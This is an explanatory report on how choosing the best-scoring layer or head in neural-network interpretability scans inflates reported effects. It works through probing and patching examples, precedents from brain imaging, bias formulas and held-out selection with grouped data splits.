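# Selection Bias and Multiple-Comparison Correction When Interpretability Studies Choose a Layer After Seeing the Data

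## Layer scans and the claims drawn from them

Interpretability is the study of which parts of a neural network carry which information and which parts an answer depends on. Many studies take the same measurement at every layer and report the layer with the largest result. Selection bias arises when researchers use the same data to choose that layer and to score it. Every measured score is partly luck, and the top layer has usually had more good luck than the rest, so its score is higher than its true value on average. Statisticians also call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace warnings about choosing and testing a hypothesis on the same data back to the 1940s.

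### What a scan measures

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. A layer is one processing step that computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. Within a layer, several attention heads separately carry information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token on its own. Activations are the numbers these parts produce for a particular text, so they change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training.

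*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) looked for traces of demographic identity in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The model's residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token, and each head outputs 128. The stream sums everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have added, so a signal that only a few heads carry can get lost in it, and a researcher may find that signal in a head after missing it in the stream. "Location" here means any place where someone measures or changes activations: a layer, a head, or a layer at one token position.

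Probing is one of the two most common measurements in layer scans. The researcher runs the model over labelled texts, saves the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from them. The layer's score is the probe's accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on. Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a good score shows a correlation between the activations and the labelled property, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information in its own predictions.

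Activation patching instead changes the model's activations while it runs. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies the activations at one location from the France run into the Italy run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that location plays some causal role in producing the answer. The recovery rate is the share of examples in which the patch restores the first text's answer.

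A layer scan repeats either of these measurements, or any other, at every layer or other location of a model. Robbani used a third kind of score. For pairs of demographic groups, he measured the distance between the model's activations and the distance between the groups' real answers in Pew surveys, then took the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

### From 6,400 results to one sentence

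Suppose a researcher has 200 pairs of texts and a 32-layer model, and patches what each layer adds to the residual stream, one layer at a time. (The numbers are invented.) That makes 200 × 32 = 6,400 patched runs, each a success or a failure. Averaging over the texts leaves 32 recovery rates, some of which look like this:

| Layer | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
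| Answers restored, of 200 | 38 | 49 | 59 | 62 | 57 | 44 | 9 |
| Recovery rate | 19% | 24.5% | 29.5% | 31% | 28.5% | 22% | 4.5% |

The researcher plots the curve and reports that recovery peaks at layer 20, at 31%. In the abstract, the researcher writes that "the effect is at layer 20". The plot is fine, but layer 20 beat layer 19 by only three texts out of 200. Another 200 pairs could easily have put layer 19 first, and the researcher would then have named layer 19 with the same confidence.

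### Five things the sentence can mean

The weakest reading of a layer scan is that some layer shows an effect, regardless of which one. This result could be a false positive, because testing 32 layers gives 32 chances for an effect to appear by luck. A significance test that accounts for all 32 attempts can check for this.

A second reader concludes that the effect is 31% at the best layer. A corrected p-value doesn't support this claim, because an effect can be real and still smaller than the score at the best layer. Supporting the claim requires data that weren't used to choose the layer, or an estimate that accounts for the choice. For groups defined by age and party, Robbani's best head had a correlation of 0.74 when he took the maximum, and 0.59 to 0.63 under his two held-out corrections.

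A claim that an effect appears "at layer 20 and not at layer 10" is about a difference between layers, so that difference has to be tested directly. A significant result at one layer and a non-significant result at the other do not establish it. Such contrasts can also be wrong outright. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examined a method that attributes bias to individual attention heads, which had been reported to concentrate in late layers. It averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's score, and found a centre of 11.72 on a Qwen model and 13.67 on a Llama model. An even spread would give 13.5 and 15.5 respectively, so both centres were earlier than expected under an even spread. None of the eight combinations of model, baseline and labeller tested showed the late concentration. The early tilt is less certain because it depended on the choice of baseline. The scores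 were highly repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95, so noise is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

A fourth version places the effect in a band, a set of usually adjacent layers that the study treats as one location. In the invented scan, "layers 19 to 21" would be a more defensible summary than "layer 20", though the study would have to justify the band's boundaries as well as the size of the effect. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) used separate validation data to choose layer 19 of a Qwen model, fixed that choice before the test comparisons, and printed the full curve, which stays high from about layer 16 to layer 23. It therefore makes a claim about a stage of processing somewhere past the middle of the network, without claiming that layer 19 would be special in another model.

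The last of the five claims, popular with people who build probes, is that an intermediate layer beats the final one. The comparison favors the intermediate layer because it compares the best of all the other layers with a single fixed one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) scanned GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, two small language models with 12 layers each. On the harder of its two kinds of data, the last layer never came first in eight combinations of model and bias type. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all 12 layers were equally good and their noise independent, the last one would still miss first place all eight times with probability (11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.50. The size of the gap is better evidence, provided the layer was chosen on other data. It ranged from 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones.

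*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) tested the same claim on networks that process electrical recordings of the brain. It compared layers in 36 combinations of six models, trained or untrained, and three datasets. In 9 combinations, the intermediate layer led when it was chosen using test scores but trailed when it was chosen using validation data. In 11, an intermediate layer still led when chosen using validation data. The claim is therefore sometimes true, but a curve whose peak is chosen using test scores cannot identify those cases.

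### Counting the candidates

All five claims get harder to support as the number of candidates grows, and that number is often larger than the published plot suggests. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer:

| What the study tries | How to count | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | | 32 |
| Bands of adjacent layers, any length | 32 + 31 + … + 1 | 528 |
| Attention heads | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
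| All locations in Robbani's scan | 33 + 1,024 + 32 | 1,089 |
| The same with each of his 4 prompt templates | 1,089 × 4 | 4,356 |
| Patches 1, 3 or 5 layers long, at 5 token positions, on 2 metrics | (32 + 30 + 28) × 5 × 2 | 900 |

The 528 bands include the 32 single layers, each counted as a band of length one. In Robbani's total, the 33 are readings of the residual stream and the last 32 are the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. He repeated the search for six types of demographic group, which makes 26,136 correlations.

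If the layers don't have to be adjacent, there are far more possible sets. A pool of 8 layers has 255 non-empty subsets, and a pool of 32 has more than four billion. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user), searched combinations of layers at each set size and kept the one with the highest probe accuracy. It selected nine layers of Gemma-2-2B and eleven of Gemma-2-9B. A list chosen this way does not establish where sycophancy is located in the model.

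These totals overstate the number of independent chances because neighbouring layers are similar. The residual stream after layer 20, for example, is the stream after layer 19 plus what layer 20 adds. But the count should also include every metric or token position that the researcher tried and then dropped, which readers of the paper usually can't see.

### The precedents in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated the same problem in 2009. Functional MRI divides the brain into tens of thousands or more small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and analysts commonly run the same test in each. A voxel is analogous to a layer or head in a layer scan.

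Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight. After correction for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

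The salmon study shows how the first claim, that an effect exists somewhere, can be false. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined a subtler error they called double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to analyse and to analyse it. They used all their scanner runs to select voxels that distinguished the experimental conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified which task a person was doing with over 90% accuracy, but did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels using independent data, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the task in the real data. Accuracy for the kind of object the person was looking at dropped to about 75% but stayed significant. Separating training and test runs did not prevent the bias because the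 test runs had already been used to select the voxels. The same problem arises in a layer scan when each probe has a clean test set but the researcher uses the test scores to choose the layer.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were false, because those claims might not depend on the distorted results.

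In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) estimated that, because brain scans and personality scales are noisy, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of about 0.74. Published values often exceeded that. They wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and received replies from 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Vul and colleagues reproduced the pattern with pure noise by simulating ten subjects and 10,000 voxels and keeping the voxels that passed p < 0.01. With ten subjects, a voxel needs a correlation of roughly 0.7 to pass, so the selected voxels will show a high correlation whatever the true relationship is.

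Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound confirmatory methods, though they agreed that analysts must account for multiple testing. Much of the disagreement disappears when the question of whether a correlation exists is separated from the question of how large it is. A properly corrected test can establish that a correlation exists somewhere even if the reported value is far too high. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues make the same distinction between false positives, which come from running too many uncorrected tests, and inflated effect sizes, which come from measuring effects on the same data used to select them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from interpretability,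 in which standard methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### A layer for a tool, a layer as a finding

Some people scan layers to build a working tool, such as a probe that flags dishonest answers. They treat the layer as a setting, like a learning rate. They need an unbiased score for the finished probe on new data, but it doesn't matter to them if layer 19 would have worked just as well as layer 20. That would be a serious problem for someone claiming that the model does a computation at layer 20.

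*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* shows the two coming apart.

The 2026 paper took a trained network that made 453 test errors, used a diagnostic to pick three of its seven groups of layers, and retrained only those, for a net gain of 9. There are only 35 ways to choose three groups from seven, so the paper ran the same repair on all of them, and the diagnosed trio ranked 11th. The repair worked modestly, but it provided no evidence that the fault lay in those three groups, since a random pick would do at least as well 31% of the time. The same trio had scored a gain of 22 in an earlier run, which suggests that much of the difference between trios was noise.

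A claim about where a computation happens therefore needs a comparison with other locations and the right kind of measurement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made among its failure modes, for instance when a researcher can decode a concept from a layer and reports that the network computes it there. Robbani's results are a clear example. One head in layer 11 mirrored the real differences of opinion between groups in all six types of group he examined. A probe on that head's 128 numbers came 21 to 31% closer to the survey answers than the model's own answers did. Robbani then patched that head alone in three of the six types. The model's predictions did not move significantly towards the group whose activations he had copied in for any of the three. For groups defined by race and religion, the predictions moved away from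 that group, and the patch did worse than a control patch of random heads in all 12 pairs of groups. Other layers may hold copies of the same information, which a patch at a single layer would leave untouched.

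## How much choosing the best layer inflates its score

The score measured at layer k is X_k = μ_k + ε_k, where μ_k is the score the layer would get with unlimited data and ε_k is the error from having only a sample. Over many repetitions of the study, this error averages to zero if the layer is fixed in advance, but not if each repetition picks the layer with the highest score. Selection bias is the average error at the layer picked. This bias is not specific to neural networks. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes it for both the most successful of several treatments and the machine-learning model with the best measured performance.

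### The best of 32 useless probes

In the simplest case, m layers have the same true score, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, which is the standard error of one layer's score. The bias from choosing the highest-scoring layer is then s times the expected value of the largest of m draws from a standard normal distribution.

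If Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x, the chance that all m draws do is Φ(x)^m. With 32 layers, that chance is one half at x ≈ 2.02, so in half of all scans the layer with the highest draw scores more than two standard errors too high. The highest draw averages slightly more, 2.07, compared with 1.63 for 12 layers and about 3.25 for 1,024 attention heads.

A probe that has learned nothing, tested on 100 yes-or-no items split evenly between the two answers, gets 50% right on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. If a researcher trains such a probe at each of 32 layers and the scores are independent, the best score will average 2.07 standard errors above 50%. The researcher who reports that score will therefore report 50 + 2.07 × 5, or about 60%, on average, even though no layer holds any information about the answer. With 10,000 items, the standard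 error is half a point and the best probe averages about 51%.

| Independent layers | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Best useless probe, 100 items | Best useless probe, 10,000 items | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 58% | 50.8% | 46% |
| 32 | 2.07 | 60% | 51.0% | 81% |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 66% | 51.6% | over 99.9% |

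The bias depends much more on the number of items than on the number of layers. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 raises the bias by a little over half, while using a hundred times as many items cuts it to a tenth.

The last column follows from the same reasoning. Each test of a useless layer has a 5% chance of a false positive, so all 32 tests avoid one with probability 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, and at least one false positive occurs the other 81% of the time. A corrected test reduces that chance to 5%. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the score, so it contains the chosen layer's true score only if the largest of the 32 errors is smaller than that, which again happens about 19% of the time. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, the usual 90% interval contained the true value of the selected result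 in fewer than 1% of datasets with no signal, 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one.

### Errors that layers have in common

In real models, the errors in different layers' scores are correlated, because neighbouring layers are similar and a study scores every layer on the same items. If the sample happens to contain many easy items, every probe scores higher.

A standard model, also used in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), splits each layer's error into a part common to all layers and a part specific to that layer. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the common part has weight √ρ and the specific part has weight √(1 − ρ). The common part adds no bias because it moves all the scores together, without changing which layer comes first, and averages zero. The bias comes only from the specific parts, so correlation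 multiplies it by √(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.9, that factor is 0.32, so about a third of the bias remains. On 100 items, the best of the 32 useless probes then scores about 53% on average instead of 60%, and the chance of at least one false positive drops from 81% to roughly 15%.

The common part is still error, and it affects the winner as much as any other layer. This complicates the defence in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which measured a partial correlation at each layer of several models and argued that choosing a layer inflated the score only slightly, because the curves are smooth and the top three candidates differ by less than 0.015. Smoothness is reasonable evidence, since independent errors would make the curve jagged. The closeness of the top three is much weaker evidence. It means a researcher would lose little by choosing the second-best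 layer, but the top three of 32 useless probes would also be within a few points of each other, and all of them would be too high. When the study scored its chosen layers again on separate test data, the result fell in nine of 12 models. This is at most a hint of bias, since a fair coin gives nine or more heads in 12 tosses about 7% of the time. The largest fall, from 0.275 to 0.236, was in a small Qwen model, and the study attributed it to averaging over fewer runs.

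Correlation also undermines the common practice of trusting a peak because the neighbouring layers look high too. If neighbouring layers share most of their error, a layer that scores high by chance will usually have neighbours that do too. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes a model's representations of proteins, looked for the first layer at which a signal appears. It required the score to exceed a chance-based threshold at five adjacent layers, because in its simulations a run of three still let through severe false positives when the errors were correlated as they are in a transformer.

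### Layers that really differ

So far every layer has had the same true score, which is the worst case. The winning layer's error is one of the m errors, so it can't be larger than the largest of them, and it always equals the largest when the layers are equally good. If one layer is clearly better than the rest, it comes first whether its error is positive or negative, so its error averages close to zero.

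*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) turns this into an upper limit of s√(2 ln m), which holds whatever the true scores are and whether or not the errors are independent. For 32 layers the limit is 2.63 standard errors. The study tests automatic changes to the software around a language model. One measurement had a standard deviation of 0.023, and each search tried between 10 and about 30 candidates, so the winner's score could be too high by 0.05 to 0.06 on average. That was more than the study's threshold of 0.035, and the study measured the affected searches again before reporting them. Averaging four measurements per candidate would have halved the limit.

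Between these extremes, the bias depends on how large the real differences are relative to the noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula based on the share of variation in measured scores that comes from real differences. If the true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the formula amounts to dividing the worst-case bias by √(1 + τ²/s²). When the real differences are as large as the noise (τ = s), 71% of the worst-case bias remains, and when they are three times as large (τ = 3s), 32% remains.

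The raw number of layers is therefore a poor guide to the bias. In the invented scan of 200 text pairs, layer 20 restored 31% of the answers and layer 32 restored 4.5%, so layer 32 had no realistic chance of scoring highest. Only layers 19 and 21 had a serious chance of beating layer 20. The standard error at layer 20 is 3.3 points, and the largest of three independent standard normal draws averages 0.85, so the bias would be about 2.8 points if those three layers were equally good and their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the bias would be 0.9 points. A reader could reasonably assume the true figure is 28 to 30%.

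A confidence interval can be right often on average but still fail when the wrong layer scores highest. In another simulation, Neufeld and colleagues gave one candidate a true value of 4 standard errors and all the others zero. The 90% interval for the winner contained its true value 94% of the time when the best candidate scored highest, but never when any other candidate did.

Even a single candidate's score can be inflated if the researcher reports it only when it looks good. Suppose a harmful change has a true effect of −e, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. The measured effect is unbiased across all attempts, but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that it is about 1.53e too high on average among attempts with a positive result. Selective publication can inflate scores in the same way when a study fixes one layer in advance but goes unpublished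 if that layer shows nothing.

### Sizes measured in language models

A reader can quickly check a published scan by multiplying the standard error by the expected largest draw and comparing the product with the claimed effect. The bias is a serious concern when there are tens or low hundreds of examples, when the search covers hundreds of locations, or when many layers have nearly equal scores. It is usually negligible with thousands of examples and a dozen layers, or when one layer scores far above the rest.

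Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found fairly little inflation in *Character Information in Language Models*. They probed 16 language models for spelling facts, such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task and 12 layers. For 12 equally good, independent layers, the calculation above gives a bias of up to 2.9 points of accuracy. When they chose the layer using separate data, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 points lower than at the best-looking layer, depending on the task, and the gap was no larger in deeper models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a similar check on a hallucination detector that combines a few layers, with a bias of at most 0.010.

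In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether the activations of four Polish language models, with 32 to 60 layers each, could separate the names of 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones. He used a probe and, separately, a pair of statistics on how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons. He then shuffled the labels thousands of times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the choice of layer. On shuffled labels, the best layer's AUC averaged around 0.65, and its 95th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the model and method.

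Part of that excess over 0.5 comes from the scoring rule. Brzezinka counted an AUC of 0.4 as 0.6, reasoning that a reliably wrong detector is still informative, so even a single useless layer would average about 0.55. The rest comes from choosing the highest score. With 84 names, the best of 32 to 60 independent useless layers should average 0.65 to 0.66 under this rule, which is close to what he found. The match doesn't prove that the layers were independent, because cross-validation adds noise to the probe scores and the analysis also chose between the two concentration statistics. But it is a reason not to assume that similarity between layers will remove the bias.

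With the true labels, searching the same layers introduced almost no bias. The best layers scored between 0.946 and 1.000. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half the names and scored it on the other half, the scores fell by at most 0.018. A layer's measured AUC varies little when its true AUC is near 1, and layers without a signal couldn't score as high.

In a harder test, he used only the famous athletes and tried to predict which ones a model would describe correctly. For the smallest model, under the most lenient grading, that left 19 correct and 23 incorrect cases. The better of the two statistics reached an AUC of 0.698 at its best layer. With so few cases, the best of 32 independent layers with no signal would average about 0.71, so there is no reason to think that this layer contained any signal.

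*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used the same kind of shuffling for a search over 29 layers, and none of its 200 shuffles matched the real result. Comparing two models can involve many more candidates, since two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had to allow for the inflation from taking the most similar pair.

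The choice of layer can be unreliable even when the bias from choosing it is negligible. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted from a model's activations whether it would solve each of 444 programming tasks, and repeated the choice among eight late layers on 50 random splits of the tasks. Layer 30 came first most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, followed by layer 29 in 13. Brzezinka found something similar when he changed how strongly he clipped extreme activations in the smallest model. At layer 22, one of his statistics fell from about 0.94 to 0.51, which is chance, but another layer reached 0.91 under the new setting, so the signal was still detectable, though no longer at layer 22.

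### The evaluation of EEG models

Jeon and colleagues measured how much choosing a layer by its test score changes the result. They used five public EEG models and one of their own, along with an untrained version of each that had the same architecture but random weights. At every stage of each network (a "location" in this report), they averaged the activations over each five-second window of recording and trained a logistic-regression probe on these averages. The output stage is the last one.

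Their validation data served as the selection set and their test data as the evaluation set. They defined:

- the validation-selected stage, ŝ, as the stage with the highest validation score;
- the peak-minus-output gap as the test score at ŝ minus the test score at the output stage;
- the selection penalty as the highest test score at any stage minus the test score at ŝ.

A positive gap means an intermediate layer scores higher than the output. The penalty is how much a researcher's main reported score would have risen if they had used the test scores to choose the layer.

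Across all 36 cells (combinations of network and dataset), the mean penalty was 0.034. The largest was 0.191, for the trained EEGPT model on APAVA, a dataset of Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls. Selecting the stage on test data would have put an intermediate stage ahead of the output by more than 0.01 in 23 cells. With selection on validation data, an intermediate stage kept a lead of more than 0.01 in 11 cells, while in 9 others the lead reversed and the selected stage trailed the output by more than 0.01.

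| Dataset | Task | Validation / test windows | Mean penalty | Reversals, of 12 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or not | 157 / 159 | 0.075 | 5 |
| BCI IV 2a | Which of four movements a person imagines | 1,152 / 1,152 | 0.016 | 2 |
| Lee2019 | Which of two movements a person imagines | 520 / 2,600 | 0.011 | 2 |

The penalty was largest where there were fewest test windows, which fits the theory. The average of 0.034 is therefore not representative of any of the datasets. APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total, and the average combines two metrics, since the study scored BCI IV 2a by accuracy and the other two datasets by AUC.

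### What the penalty measures

The penalty is the highest test score minus one stage's test score, so it is zero when the two selections agree and positive otherwise. It was zero to three decimal places in 10 of the 36 cells. Because a single disagreement makes the average positive, a positive average isn't evidence of bias by itself.

The penalty's size is also hard to interpret because it includes more than selection bias. Let t be the stage with the highest test score. The penalty is the test error at t, plus the true difference between t and ŝ, minus the test error at ŝ. The first term is the selection bias. The second is positive whenever ŝ, which was chosen on the validation data, is truly worse than t, and this can easily happen with 157 windows. The third averages zero because the test data played no part in choosing ŝ. On APAVA and BCI IV 2a, the validation and test data also came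 from different people, and the best stage for one group may not be the best for another. On Lee2019, both came from the same people.

The trained LaBraM model's best stage on APAVA had a test AUC of 0.989, compared with about 0.92 for its output stage and about 0.81 for the stage chosen by validation score. If the 159 test windows were independent, the 0.18 gap between the best and chosen stages would be far too large to be luck, and would suggest that the validation scores led to a bad choice. But the windows came from only four people, so the best stage may have suited those four by chance, and we can't tell from these data which explanation is right. The choice of stage was also unstable because some validation scores were nearly tied. In two runs with the LUNA model on APAVA, slightly different validation scores led to different stages, and the trained network's advantage over its untrained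 twin was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

The reversals are more informative than the average penalty because the gap, unlike the penalty, can have either sign, and because they concern the conclusion readers would have drawn. The trained LuMamba model on APAVA, for example, went from a lead of 0.006 to a deficit of 0.139. But in four of the nine cells the original lead was under 0.01, which a careful researcher wouldn't have reported as an advantage. The nine cells show that a researcher who followed the proper procedure would have chosen a worse stage than the default, but not that the output stage is the best, since a poor choice on the validation data can also produce a reversal. Jeon and colleagues also describe the study as exploratory, because they introduced the validation rule after seeing the first results.

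### Advantages that remain after a fair choice

The largest surviving gap, 0.202, was in the team's own model on Lee2019, where an early stage scored 0.708 and the output only about 0.51. The untrained version had a gap of 0.183 in the same place, so training explains very little of the trained model's gap. The advantage came from the architecture, whose first processing steps kept a signal that later ones lost. Four of the six trained networks with a surviving gap had untrained versions with one too. Choosing the stage on separate data removes the bias in its score, but only a comparison with an untrained version can show whether the model learned anything there.

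Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, found a more consistent advantage for intermediate layers. They tested five models on three tasks, choosing layers on development data and scoring them on recordings from held-out people. They also varied how they summarised a layer. Averaging all of its outputs into one set of numbers, as Jeon and colleagues did, discards differences between electrodes and over time. Picking a better summary for the last layer improved its score in all 15 conditions, so averaging caused part of its apparent weakness. With that summary fixed, choosing a different layer improved the score further in 12 of the 15.

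In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, the selected layer's advantage over the last layer did come from training. On a task involving the brain's response to images, two trained encoders reached an AUC of about 0.74 at the selected layer but only 0.69 and 0.64 at the last, while untrained encoders scored about 0.705 at both. The advantage disappeared when they adapted one model to this task with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The last layer rose from 0.688 to 0.796, slightly above the 0.786 of the intermediate layer that had been best before.

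## Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another

A researcher can remove selection bias by choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains that classical statistics assumes analysts made every modelling decision independently of the data they use for inference. Choosing the layer on separate data satisfies that assumption, so ordinary confidence intervals and p-values are valid for the chosen layer.

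### The procedure

For a probe, the steps are:

1. Divide the examples into a training set, a selection set and an evaluation set.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Score every probe on the selection set and choose the layer with the highest score.
4. Freeze that layer, along with anything else still open, such as the token position, the prompt template or the strength of regularisation.
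5. Score the frozen probe once on the evaluation set and report the result.

Activation patching involves no training, so it needs only a selection set and an evaluation set. A direction computed by averaging activations, such as the difference between the mean activations on honest and dishonest answers, also needs a training set.

The rules for breaking ties between layers, standardising activations and retraining the chosen probe are worth settling in advance. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probed language models for information about later events in a story, broke ties in favour of the earlier layer and standardised all activations using the training set alone. It did not retrain the chosen probe on the combined training and selection data, though this would also have been legitimate because it does not use the evaluation data. When examples are scarce, cross-validation inside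 the training set can replace a separate selection set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers this way, then scored its probes on separate datasets.

Keeping the chosen layer fixed mostly takes discipline. A researcher who switches layers after a disappointing evaluation score has turned the evaluation set into a second selection set. To guard against this, *Before the Choice* (2026) fixed its protocol and 16 predictors, ran the model on 4,800 reserved test cases, and stored the activations separately from the answers. It then opened the two together once and changed no settings or thresholds afterwards.

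A study can still publish the full curve of scores across layers, provided its headline number comes from the layer it fixed before looking at the test scores. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA, did something similar when it compared several ways of reading out each model's activations. It reported the best result as a diagnostic of how much the readout matters, and separately reported the test score of the readout it had chosen on validation data.

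### What the final score estimates

Let k̂ be the layer that scored highest on the selection set. Its score on the evaluation set is μ_k̂ + ε′_k̂, where μ_k̂ is its true score and ε′_k̂ is the evaluation set's own sampling error. The selection set holds no information about that error, so the error averages zero whichever layer was chosen. If 32 probes all perform at chance, the best of them on 100 selection items will average about 60% on those items and 50% on new ones.

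The score is therefore unbiased for layer k̂, which may not be the best layer. Suppose two layers have true recovery rates of 31% and 28%, and the selection set has 100 text pairs. If their errors are independent, the worse layer will score higher about 32% of the time. This lowers the chosen layer's true recovery rate by only about one percentage point on average, but a researcher who reports where the effect peaks will name the wrong layer about a third of the time.

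An ordinary train/test split keeps memorised texts from inflating a probe's score, but it doesn't prevent selection bias when the same test set is used to choose the layer. A researcher who picks the layer by test score, a practice that Jeon and colleagues examined in EEG models, has used the test set for selection and needs a third set for the final score.

### Keeping related examples together

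The argument for an unbiased score depends on the evaluation examples being new. They aren't new if the selection or training set contains near-copies of them, so items that share a template, persona, subject or source text should all go into the same set.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, describes a leak of this kind in a probe trained to detect when a passage contradicts what a model has learned. The probe's training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, so each example appears twice, once with a conflict and once without. A random split of the rows often puts one version in training and the other in the test set. With an 80/20 split, this happens to about four in five test rows. At layer 8, the probe's accuracy under a random split was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it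 gave test passages the labels of their near-copies in the training data, which were the opposite of the correct ones. When Yen kept both versions together, accuracy rose to 56%.

Leaks between training and test data more often raise scores, but Kirin (2026) found one that raised one probe's score and lowered another's. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* corrects earlier versions of the same paper, in which a linear probe compared a model's activations on two replies and picked the one a person had preferred. It was right 84.5% of the time, but the test rows came from the same pairs of replies as the training rows. When each pair was kept on one side of the split, accuracy was 61.5%. Kirin also fixed an error in truncating long conversations, but that fix raised accuracy by four to five points, so it doesn't explain the fall. The score of a second probe, which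 judged one reply at a time, rose from 21.75% to 54.9%. The original paper had taken the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. In the corrected results, the two probes rank pairs about equally well.

A leak can also change which candidate scores highest. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested hallucination detectors on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On a Mistral model, a small neural network probe scored an AUC of 0.867 under a random split, ahead of a perturbation-based detector at 0.846. When the split kept all questions about each scientist together, the probe's AUC fell to 0.681, while the perturbation-based detector's fell only to 0.824. A leak could similarly change the ranking of layers, since some layers probably keep more of the wording or names that near-copies share.

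Some near-copies are hard to spot from the texts. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a probe to tell apart two models that should have been indistinguishable, because their fine-tuning data differed only at random. The AUC was close to 1. Some of the activation vectors were identical to the last bit, and copies had landed in both the training and test folds. Grouping the duplicates removed the leak. Any study can quickly check for such duplicates by comparing all activation vectors with one another before splitting the data.

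In other cases, grouping makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which detects errors planted in a model's reasoning, kept all variants of a problem in one fold and found that AUC changed by at most 0.003 in five models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed positions in long sequences, where neighbouring positions are very similar. Its median score at the best layer was 0.986 with random positions held out and 0.976 with whole sequences held out. However, only the stricter splits showed that, for one family of sequences, the score fell steadily as a parameter increased.

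| Study and measure | What has to stay together | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin, comparing two replies, accuracy | Both replies to a request | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| Kirin, one reply at a time, accuracy | Both replies to a request | 21.75% | 54.9% |
| Yen, layer 8, accuracy | Both versions of a passage | 24.4% | 56% |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, network on Llama, AUC | Questions about one person | 0.904 | 0.765 |
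| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, network on Qwen, AUC | Questions about one person | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, R² | Positions in one sequence | 0.986 | 0.976 |

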